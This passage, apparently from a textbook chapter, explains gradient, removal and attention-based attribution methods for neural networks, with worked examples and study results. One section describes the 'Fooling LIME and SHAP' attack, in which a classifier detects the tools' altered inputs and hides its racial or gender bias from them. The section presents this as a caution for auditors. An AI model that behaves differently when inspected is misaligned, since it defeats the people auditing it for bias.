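Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. This check is necessary but not sufficient. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. The altered photograph would pass the check as a baseline for an elephant photograph, but traces of the microscope could appear in the attribution map.

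The attributions also depend on the images between the baseline and the input. If the baseline is black, these include very dark versions of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Blur Integrated Gradients instead starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to avoid regions where the gradient is misleading, but it no longer guarantees equal scores for interchangeable features. Both methods still require choosing a baseline to compare the photograph with.

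### How many steps to use

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), this sum gives each input a score of 3(1 + 1/m).

| Steps (m) | Score for each input | Sum of scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.30 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 1% |
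| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.3% |

With one step and a baseline of zero, the method is gradient times input. Computing each gradient at the midpoint of its step would give exactly 3 here for any m, so where the points are placed can matter as much as how many there are. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear.

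Completeness provides a numerical check on the scores. The user subtracts the network's output on the baseline from its output on the input and compares the difference with the sum of the scores. If the gap is too large, the user can increase the number of steps. When the two outputs are almost equal, a percentage error is meaningless, and the absolute gap is a better guide. Inaccurate scores can still pass the check because errors in different pixels can cancel, and scores computed from a poor baseline can also pass.

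Accurate attribution scores can reveal faults in a network. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues found that several atoms got identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not properly combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms. In a network that classified questions, they found that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards a yes-or-no answer.

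### Grad-CAM

Pixel scores are often hard to read even after smoothing. Grad-CAM gives up fine detail and scores regions instead, using the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer. Each grid, Aᵏ, is one channel. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is the gradient of the class logit y averaged over all Z positions in the grid:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

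map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 over the bird's head and a weight of 0.5 for "bird", and another has an activation of 6 over the leaves and a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum is 2 over the head and −3 over the leaves. The ReLU removes the −3, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the map to show only regions that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. The networks they used produced a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to cover the photograph.

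Deng and colleagues describe Grad-CAM, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a single formula that multiplies an average gradient by the difference between a value and its baseline. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line of images, while Grad-CAM averages it over positions in a grid and takes activations, not pixels, as its inputs.

Grad-CAM maps locate objects better than plain gradients do. On one network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.5% of photographs, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues assessed faithfulness by comparing each method's maps with how much the network's score dropped when they covered each patch of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. This favours Grad-CAM, but both correlations are weak.

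The maps also helped uncover a biased training set. A network trained to tell doctors from nurses did well on images from the search engine that had supplied its training data, but its accuracy was only 82% on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, which is better evidence than the maps that the network had relied on gender.

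In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible map for a class is no evidence that the network predicts that class.

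Averaging the gradient over positions can also hide a channel's effect. If a channel raises the logit at the top of the image and lowers it equally at the bottom, its average gradient is zero and Grad-CAM gives it zero weight. HiResCAM, a variant, instead multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position. According to Sarpong and Commey, this makes the map more faithful but less smooth.

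### Gradients that change while predictions do not

Most of these methods explain a single logit, not a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this choice has a serious drawback. Add the same function g(x) to every logit, and each exponential in the formula for the probabilities is multiplied by exp(g(x)). That factor cancels:

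exp(fᵢ + g) / Σ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

The gradient of a logit can make an input look important when it has no effect on the predicted probabilities. For example, if a network has the logits 2x₁ for "bird" and 0 for "cat", adding 5x₂ to both leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But the gradient of the "bird" logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so x₂ looks like the most important input. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to logits. It satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that it gives the same attributions for networks that compute the same function, but two classifiers with identical probabilities can have different logits.

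Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients without changing the softmax probabilities. Ordinary training does not add such a function deliberately, but the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't prevent this. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why gradient maps for ordinary networks look meaningful at all. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks to make this implicit model more accurate, the gradient maps became more structured and did better on their tests. Making it less accurate had the opposite effect. If they are right, a bright pixel may show what is typical of birds rather than what made the network choose "bird" over "cat".

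A simple precaution is to compute the gradient of the difference between two logits. In the example, (2x₁ + 5x₂) − 5x₂ = 2x₁, so x₂ drops out. The gradient of a probability is also unaffected by g, but it is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain, so the flat-function problem returns. Neither choice makes gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks with similar training losses can have very different loss gradients.

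## Computing attributions by hiding parts of the input

To test whether a classifier relies on a bird's wing, we can cover the wing and run the classifier again. This is more direct than using a gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and it requires only the model's outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods work this way and differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to examine, and how to turn the results into scores.

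The phrase "not bad" shows how much the choice of scoring matters. Suppose, with new invented figures, that a sentiment model gives these scores (the positive logit minus the negative one):

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not bad" | +0.5 |

### Occlusion and RISE

In leave-one-out, the simplest scoring rule, we hide one part of the input at a time and record how far the score falls. Hiding "not" takes the score from 0.5 to −0.8, so "not" gets +1.3. Hiding "bad" takes it to −0.2, so "bad" gets +0.7. These add up to 2, four times the phrase's score, because leave-one-out double counts in the same way as gradient times input.

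Occlusion applies the same rule to images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position to test whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two birds and either is enough for "bird", covering one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero.

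*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many regions of a photograph at once. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell is visible with probability 0.5. RISE enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, softens the cells' edges and shifts the grid by a random number of pixels. A pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. The cells are large because hiding single pixels at random can make the output change erratically and would create far more patterns to sample.

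In the example, "not" is visible in two versions, with scores of −0.2 and +0.5, so its RISE score is their average, +0.15. The RISE score for "bad" is −0.15. A pixel with no effect has a RISE score equal to the average output over all masks, which is usually not zero, so only the differences between RISE scores are meaningful.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" was brightest over a black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but the map doesn't show what the training data contained.

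### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps of LIME's linear fit:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies with a random selection of parts hidden, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. Copies closer to the original count for more.
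4. Select at most K parts, and find the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². Its coefficients are the attribution.

For "not bad", suppose all four versions appear equally often in the sample. The full phrase has a weight of 1, each version with one word hidden has 0.5, and the blank has 0.25. The best linear fit then gives "not" a coefficient of 0.8 and "bad" 0.2. It predicts 0.33 for the full phrase instead of the actual score of 0.5, because no linear model can match all four scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of error and showing it to the user.

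LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, however small its approximation error. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" is responding to the colour of the whole image, which a list of superpixels cannot express.

LIME can still expose simple shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a non-neural classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. This explanation was consistent with the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

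### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Applying them to a model means revealing the parts of the input one at a time and recording how much each part changes the score. A part's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.2 | +0.7 |
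| "bad" first | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.55 | −0.05 |

For n parts, with v(S) as the score when only the parts in S are visible, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S that excludes i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S appear before part i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions among methods that give each part one additive score:

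- Local accuracy. The scores add up to the difference between the full input and the blank, as completeness requires of Integrated Gradients.
- Missingness. A part that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency. If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its score does not fall.

They gave the name SHAP to Shapley values in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the visible features. Their main approximation, KernelSHAP, uses LIME's linear fit but requires it to match the full input and the blank exactly. A copy with s of n parts visible gets the weight

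π = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from n

For a ten-word input, a copy with one or nine visible words has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five has about 0.0014. LIME would instead give a copy with one visible word less weight than a copy with five, because the copy with one is further from the original. Deep SHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks, but it requires access to the network's internals and assumes that the features are independent.

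Deng and colleagues describe occlusion, RISE and Shapley values with one formula, a weighted average of how much the output changes when a part of the input is revealed. The methods give different weights to the possible backgrounds (which other parts are visible), so their scores measure different things.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +1.3 | +0.7 | How far the score falls if only this word is hidden |
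| RISE | +0.15 | −0.15 | The average score when this word is visible and the other is hidden half the time |
| LIME, with the weights above | +0.8 | +0.2 | The word's coefficient in a linear fit that favours copies close to the full phrase |
| Shapley values | +0.55 | −0.05 | The word's share of the total change from blank to full phrase |

Someone who wants to know what would happen without "bad" needs the leave-one-out score. Hiding "bad" would lower the score by 0.7, whereas its Shapley value of −0.05 suggests little change or a slight increase. Shapley values are suited to dividing up a total. They also handle the photograph with two birds better than occlusion does, because they give each bird half the credit.

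### Model calls and sampling error

For an image with 50 superpixels, the 2ⁿ combinations behind exact Shapley values number about 10¹⁵, so in practice people use a sample.

| Method and setting | Model calls per explanation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image | 441 |
| LIME, as Petsiuk and colleagues ran it on photographs | 1,000 |
| LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues timed it | 5,000 |
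| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |
| KernelSHAP, as Lundberg and Lee ran it on an image of a digit | 50,000 |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network. Hardware is faster now, but explaining one prediction by a commercial model that charges per call still means paying for thousands of calls.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many calls to the model. If the output varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a RISE score averaged over 4,000 masks has a standard error of about 0.005. With 50 masks it is about 0.04, which could easily hide a weak effect. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps were noisy even with thousands of masks, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

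### What replaces a hidden part

Most models cannot accept an input with a part missing, so the method has to fill in whatever it hides. Ordinary training data contains few photographs with grey rectangles or reviews with half the words missing, so training does little to determine the model's output on such inputs. The output may therefore depend on the filler as much as on what remains visible.

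| Replacement | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black | Simple | Its edges and shape can look like an object |
| Blur | Leaves no sharp edges | The model may still recognise a small blurred region |
| Infilling by a generative model | Looks natural | Costly, and the new content may be evidence in itself |
| Mask token, for text | Some language models saw it in their first stage of training | May never occur in the training data for the task |
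| Dropping patches or blocking attention to words | Puts nothing in the gap | Works only for transformers, and the input is still unusual |

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out random patches of photographs and ran a convolutional network on the results. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which look like the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image hidden, most predictions were no longer related to the original object. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical example in which masking unimportant regions pushes a model towards predicting "healthy" even when the tumour is still visible.

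This bias carries over into explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the convolutional network with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours only slightly more than random choices would. For a vision transformer, they removed the hidden patches from the input, so the LIME results agreed perfectly simply because there was no fill colour to vary. Better evidence for removing patches is that the transformer usually kept its original prediction or changed it to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping patches for the same reason.

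*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared models' accuracy on text after removing the same random words in five ways. Because the missing words were the same, any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. Mask tokens and blocked attention kept accuracy highest. Replacing word vectors with zeros, a common baseline for Integrated Gradients, lowered it by up to 10 points more. Infilling was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, so replacements that look natural are not necessarily neutral.

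Hase and colleagues accept that replacing the words caused this particular model's output to change, but they object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data. If a model learns the sentiment of single words and never sees a mask token during training, its output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and so does every score computed by comparison with that output.

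They propose adding heavily masked copies of the examples to the training data. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average and raised it on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all the differences between replacements. But the resulting explanations describe the retrained model, so the method is little help to an auditor examining a model already in use.

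Tables raise a further question, because columns are often correlated. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which is always equal to x₁. Both are 1 for this person, and both average 0. There are two common ways to compute the Shapley values:

- Replace a hidden value with values from other people's rows, ignoring the correlation. Then x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, which matches what the model uses. But some of the inputs have different values for x₁ and x₂, which never happens in the data.
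- Replace a hidden value with values that are likely given the visible ones. The inputs are then realistic, but x₂ reveals x₁, so each gets 0.5 even though the model ignores x₂.

Covert and colleagues favour realistic inputs, arguing that only this approach is consistent with the rules of probability. It makes sense for studying the information in the data, but checking whether a model uses a particular column requires the other approach, despite its unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, and many software packages use the first one because it is easier to compute.

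### Segment size, kernel width and random seed

The size of the parts limits what an explanation can show. If one superpixel covers both the bird's foot and the branch, LIME cannot separate their effects. If the parts are very small, hiding one feather may not change the prediction because the neighbouring feathers carry the same information. Running the method at two or three sizes shows whether the conclusion depends on the size chosen.

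Kernel width can change the sign of a LIME score. In the "not bad" example, a very wide kernel gives all four versions equal weight, and the coefficients for "not" and "bad" are 0.55 and −0.05, the same as the Shapley values. A very narrow kernel gives the blank version almost no weight, and the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores of 1.3 and 0.7. Narrowing the kernel therefore changes "bad" from counting against the positive prediction to counting for it.

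The random seed determines which copies enter the sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. A simple check is to repeat the run with several seeds and disregard any difference between features that is smaller than the difference between runs. This reveals sampling error, but not the bias from a poor replacement, which is the same in every run.

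### How a biased classifier can pass inspection

The unrealistic inputs also give a dishonest developer a way to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate on real people but behave innocently when LIME or SHAP tests them. For tabular data, the version of LIME they attacked adds random noise to every value, so a yes-or-no column might contain 0.37. Such rows are easy to recognise. Their classifier has three components:

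- a biased rule that uses only race or only gender
- an innocent rule that uses an unrelated feature
- a detector, trained to tell real rows from altered ones

The classifier applies the biased rule to rows that look real and the innocent rule to all others. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on altered rows, so their explanations mostly describe the innocent rule.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities, and German loan applicants. With LIME, the innocuous feature ranked first for every held-out defendant and community and for 91% of loan applicants, while the classifier made the same decisions as the biased rule on real rows. With SHAP, the feature ranked first for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities, and 85% of applicants.

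However, the classifier built to fool SHAP matched the biased rule on only 91% of defendants, 75% of communities and 80% of applicants, because the detector mistook some real rows for altered ones. The attack also worked less well when the innocent rule combined two features. It then removed race from first place for only 67% of defendants, because SHAP scores must add up to a fixed total and tend to spread across several features.

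Changing LIME's kernel width did not stop the attack. Comparing the classifiers' decisions for real people of different races is a much simpler audit and would have exposed their bias. The experiment shows that when a developer has a reason to cheat, a LIME or SHAP explanation that reveals no bias cannot establish that the model is unbiased. It does not show that ordinary models hide bias this way, since somebody has to build the switch.

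### An impossibility theorem

Even with an honest developer and perfect sampling, we cannot use some attributions to answer certain questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers how a model behaves when one feature changes slightly from its current value. For example, someone might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether changing a watermark affects a diagnosis.

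The theorem covers attribution methods that are linear as well as complete. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary in a range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
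- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Networks with ReLUs are flexible enough for this.

Three models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. The current value is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the question is how each model behaves when x is between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Model | Output from x = 0 to 0.9 | Output from x = 0.9 to 1.1 | Attribution |
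|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 0.9 | Keeps rising, with a value of 1 at x = 1 | 1 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 1.1 | Falls, with a value of 1 at x = 1 | 1 |
| C | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 |

Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for all three functions. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of A, lowers that of B and does not change that of C. We can construct such a function for any attribution and any local behaviour by keeping the behaviour near x and adjusting the slope further away until the baseline output has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding functions of the other features leaves this feature's score unchanged.

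Anyone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell A from B. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. Their lowest chance of being correct among all rising models and their lowest among all falling models therefore add up to at most 1, and a coin toss already achieves a sum of 1.

This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image results are weaker evidence about explanations that use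 superpixels, because the tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

The theorem does not rule out every approach. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the methods tested work for linear models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can also fail on very simple functions when features are correlated, but finds that scoring groups of features can succeed. In the running example, "not bad" would get one score as a phrase.

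The most dependable option is to test the model directly on the question of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, and a model whose output changes no faster than its input. About 20,000 model calls are enough to test whether a 5% change in those features can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect at least 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives only five calls, because the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together.

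## Attribution in transformers

Gradient and removal methods also run on transformers, but with drawbacks. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that gradient methods gave noisy, unfaithful scores on large transformers, and they consider removal methods too computationally demanding for models of that size. Explaining generated text takes even more computation, because each token of an answer is a separate prediction. Attention weights looked like a convenient alternative because the model already computes them.

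In an attention step, each position has three vectors, called its query, key and value. The step compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can draw on. It turns the results into weights with softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, and uses the weights to average the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. The weights for each position are positive and add up to 1, which makes them look like shares of importance.

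### The debate over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in an older design, the recurrent network. The network processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of these vectors, which a classifier uses to make the prediction. If the weights explain the prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

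Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On film reviews, its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. For posts about baseball and hockey, both were below 0.15. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that agreement was weak partly because, in a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" also carries information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that position applies to more than that word.

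They then held the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, this shifted weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words settle the diagnosis.

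In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the search. It had set the weights separately for each text, with no trained attention step that could have produced them. They also argued that an alternative explanation does not make the original one false. They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On news topics, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 the best) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention is hardly needed for that task, so shuffling it proves little. For diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
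- They retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes.
- They trained a complete adversarial network to match the original's predictions with different attention. On film reviews it kept an F1 of 0.906 while its attention diverged by 0.405, on a scale that ends at 0.69. The weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.
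- They gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word without its context, and measured how well it could classify.

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

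The original weights helped most on both tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. On a third task, classifying types of anaemia, the adversarial weights helped just as much.

Both teams showed that networks can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, and neither result supports treating a map of attention weights as the only faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test supports using attention as a rough guide for tasks that require attention. But none of these networks was a transformer, in which many layers of attention further mix information from different words.

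A more recent experiment shows how little attention weights can reveal about a language model's behavior. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that was told not to use a particular word. The model's average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over many attention heads (the parallel attention steps within a layer), so they could hide a single head that determined the outcome.

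### Attention rollout

By the upper layers of a transformer, each position holds a mixture of many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace that mixture back to the input. It averages the weights W over the heads in each layer and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the mixed matrices of all the layers. Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, the first position attends equally to both tokens, and the second position gives 0.2 to the first token and 0.8 to itself. The mixed matrices, with one row per receiving position, are:

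- Layer 1: [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]]
- Layer 2: [[0.8, 0.2], [0, 1]]

In layer 2, the first position takes 0.8 of its content from its own layer-1 vector and 0.2 from the second position's. The first token's share of that content is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62, and the second token's share is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first position gets a flow of 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85 from the first token and 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 from the second. The computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

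"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation between a word's score and the effect of blanking out that word was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage over raw attention nearly disappeared on a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

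Rollout gives the same map for every class because it never uses the logits. It also ignores what the value vectors contain. In models that generate text, it favours early tokens, since each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Suppose the second of two tokens attends equally to both in every layer. Its attention row, once averaged with the identity matrix, is [0.25, 0.75]. The second token's own share then falls from 0.75 after one layer to 0.56 after two and 0.03 after twelve, and the rest goes to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using rollout on such models. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines attention with gradients and relevance scores to produce a different map for each class, but it removes negative contributions.

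### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts from the output and works back through the whole network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required every layer's relevance scores to add up to the model's output. This is the conservation rule. In their basic method, unit k divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

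relevance sent from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

Here a is an activation, w is a weight, and the sum covers all the inputs to k. Take a small network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1:

- unit A = x₁ + 2x₂ = 4
- unit B = 2x₁ − x₂ = 3
- output = 2A + B = 11

Unit A contributed 8 to the output and unit B contributed 3, so those are their relevance scores.

| From | To x₁ | To x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A, relevance 8 | 8 × 2/4 = 4 | 8 × 2/4 = 4 |
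| Unit B, relevance 3 | 3 × 4/3 = 4 | 3 × (−1)/3 = −1 |
| Total | 8 | 3 |

The totals add up to 11. In this network they also equal gradient times input, because the output is 4x₁ + 3x₂. The two differ in networks that need other rules.

One such rule, the ε rule, deals with contributions that nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives 5 and −4.9, the basic formula divides by 0.1 and sends back 50 and −49. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.1 shrinks the scores to 25 and −24.5, but they now add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. In practice the constant is much smaller than most denominators.

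An explanation can satisfy conservation without being meaningful. Bach and colleagues point out that a method could divide the output according to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores would add up to the output, but evidence against a class would count as evidence for it.

### AttnLRP

A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and the basic formula was not designed for this. One earlier solution, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes through the values, and none goes to the queries and keys that determined where the model attended. AttnLRP gives these steps their own rules:

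- Steps with one input and one output, such as a ReLU, pass their relevance back unchanged.
- A product sends half its relevance to each factor, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, describe. If an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4 and the result has relevance 3, each factor gets 1.5. Gradient times input would give each factor 3 and count the product twice.
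- For softmax, input i gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣRⱼ), where xᵢ is the input, sᵢ is its softmax output and R is the relevance of the outputs.

Suppose softmax turns the inputs 2 and 0.9 into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and only the first weight has relevance, 0.8. The first input then gets a relevance of 2 × (0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the second gets 0.9 × (0 − 0.25 × 0.8) = −0.18. These add up to 0.22, which is 0.58 less than the original 0.8. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.58 to a constant term, because softmax still produces positive weights when all its inputs are zero.

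This rule has a weakness similar to the one Srinivas and Fleuret found for logits. Adding 1 to both inputs leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores to 0.6 and −0.38.

The rules need little extra computation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that software can implement them as gradient times input, with changes only to the non-linear steps. Achtibat and colleagues report that their scores are more faithful than those from existing methods on three language models and on vision transformers. They also used the scores to find individual neurons that contributed to an answer. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", they switched off a neuron associated with cold and activated one associated with dry climates, and the answer changed from "Arctic" to "Desert".

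*Revisiting LRP* argues that such methods ignore the part of a transformer that encodes word order, and that this omission breaks conservation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares AttnLRP with a variant that sends no relevance through the attention weights, and reports differences between relevance scores and the effect of deleting a word. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) nevertheless applies AttnLRP's rules while a model generates text, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes AttnLRP among methods for finding the attention heads behind a behaviour.

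### Explaining generated text and visual reasoning

Explaining a classifier takes one attribution per class, but explaining a language model takes one for every token it generates, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model is given a photograph and generates "It has feathers, so it is a bird," the attribution for "bird" may go mostly to "feathers", a word the model itself generated. To find the evidence in the photograph, the method also has to explain "feathers".

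*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VTRACE, a three-step method for doing this in models that reason in words about an image.

VTRACE first scores how much each token contributes directly to every later token. The score is high if the vector that the earlier token adds through attention points in the same direction as the whole update at the later token. Before computing the scores, VTRACE subtracts the average vector for all image tokens or all text tokens. It sets negative scores to zero.

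Second, it adds up all the paths through intermediate tokens. If W is the matrix of direct scores, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the sum is:

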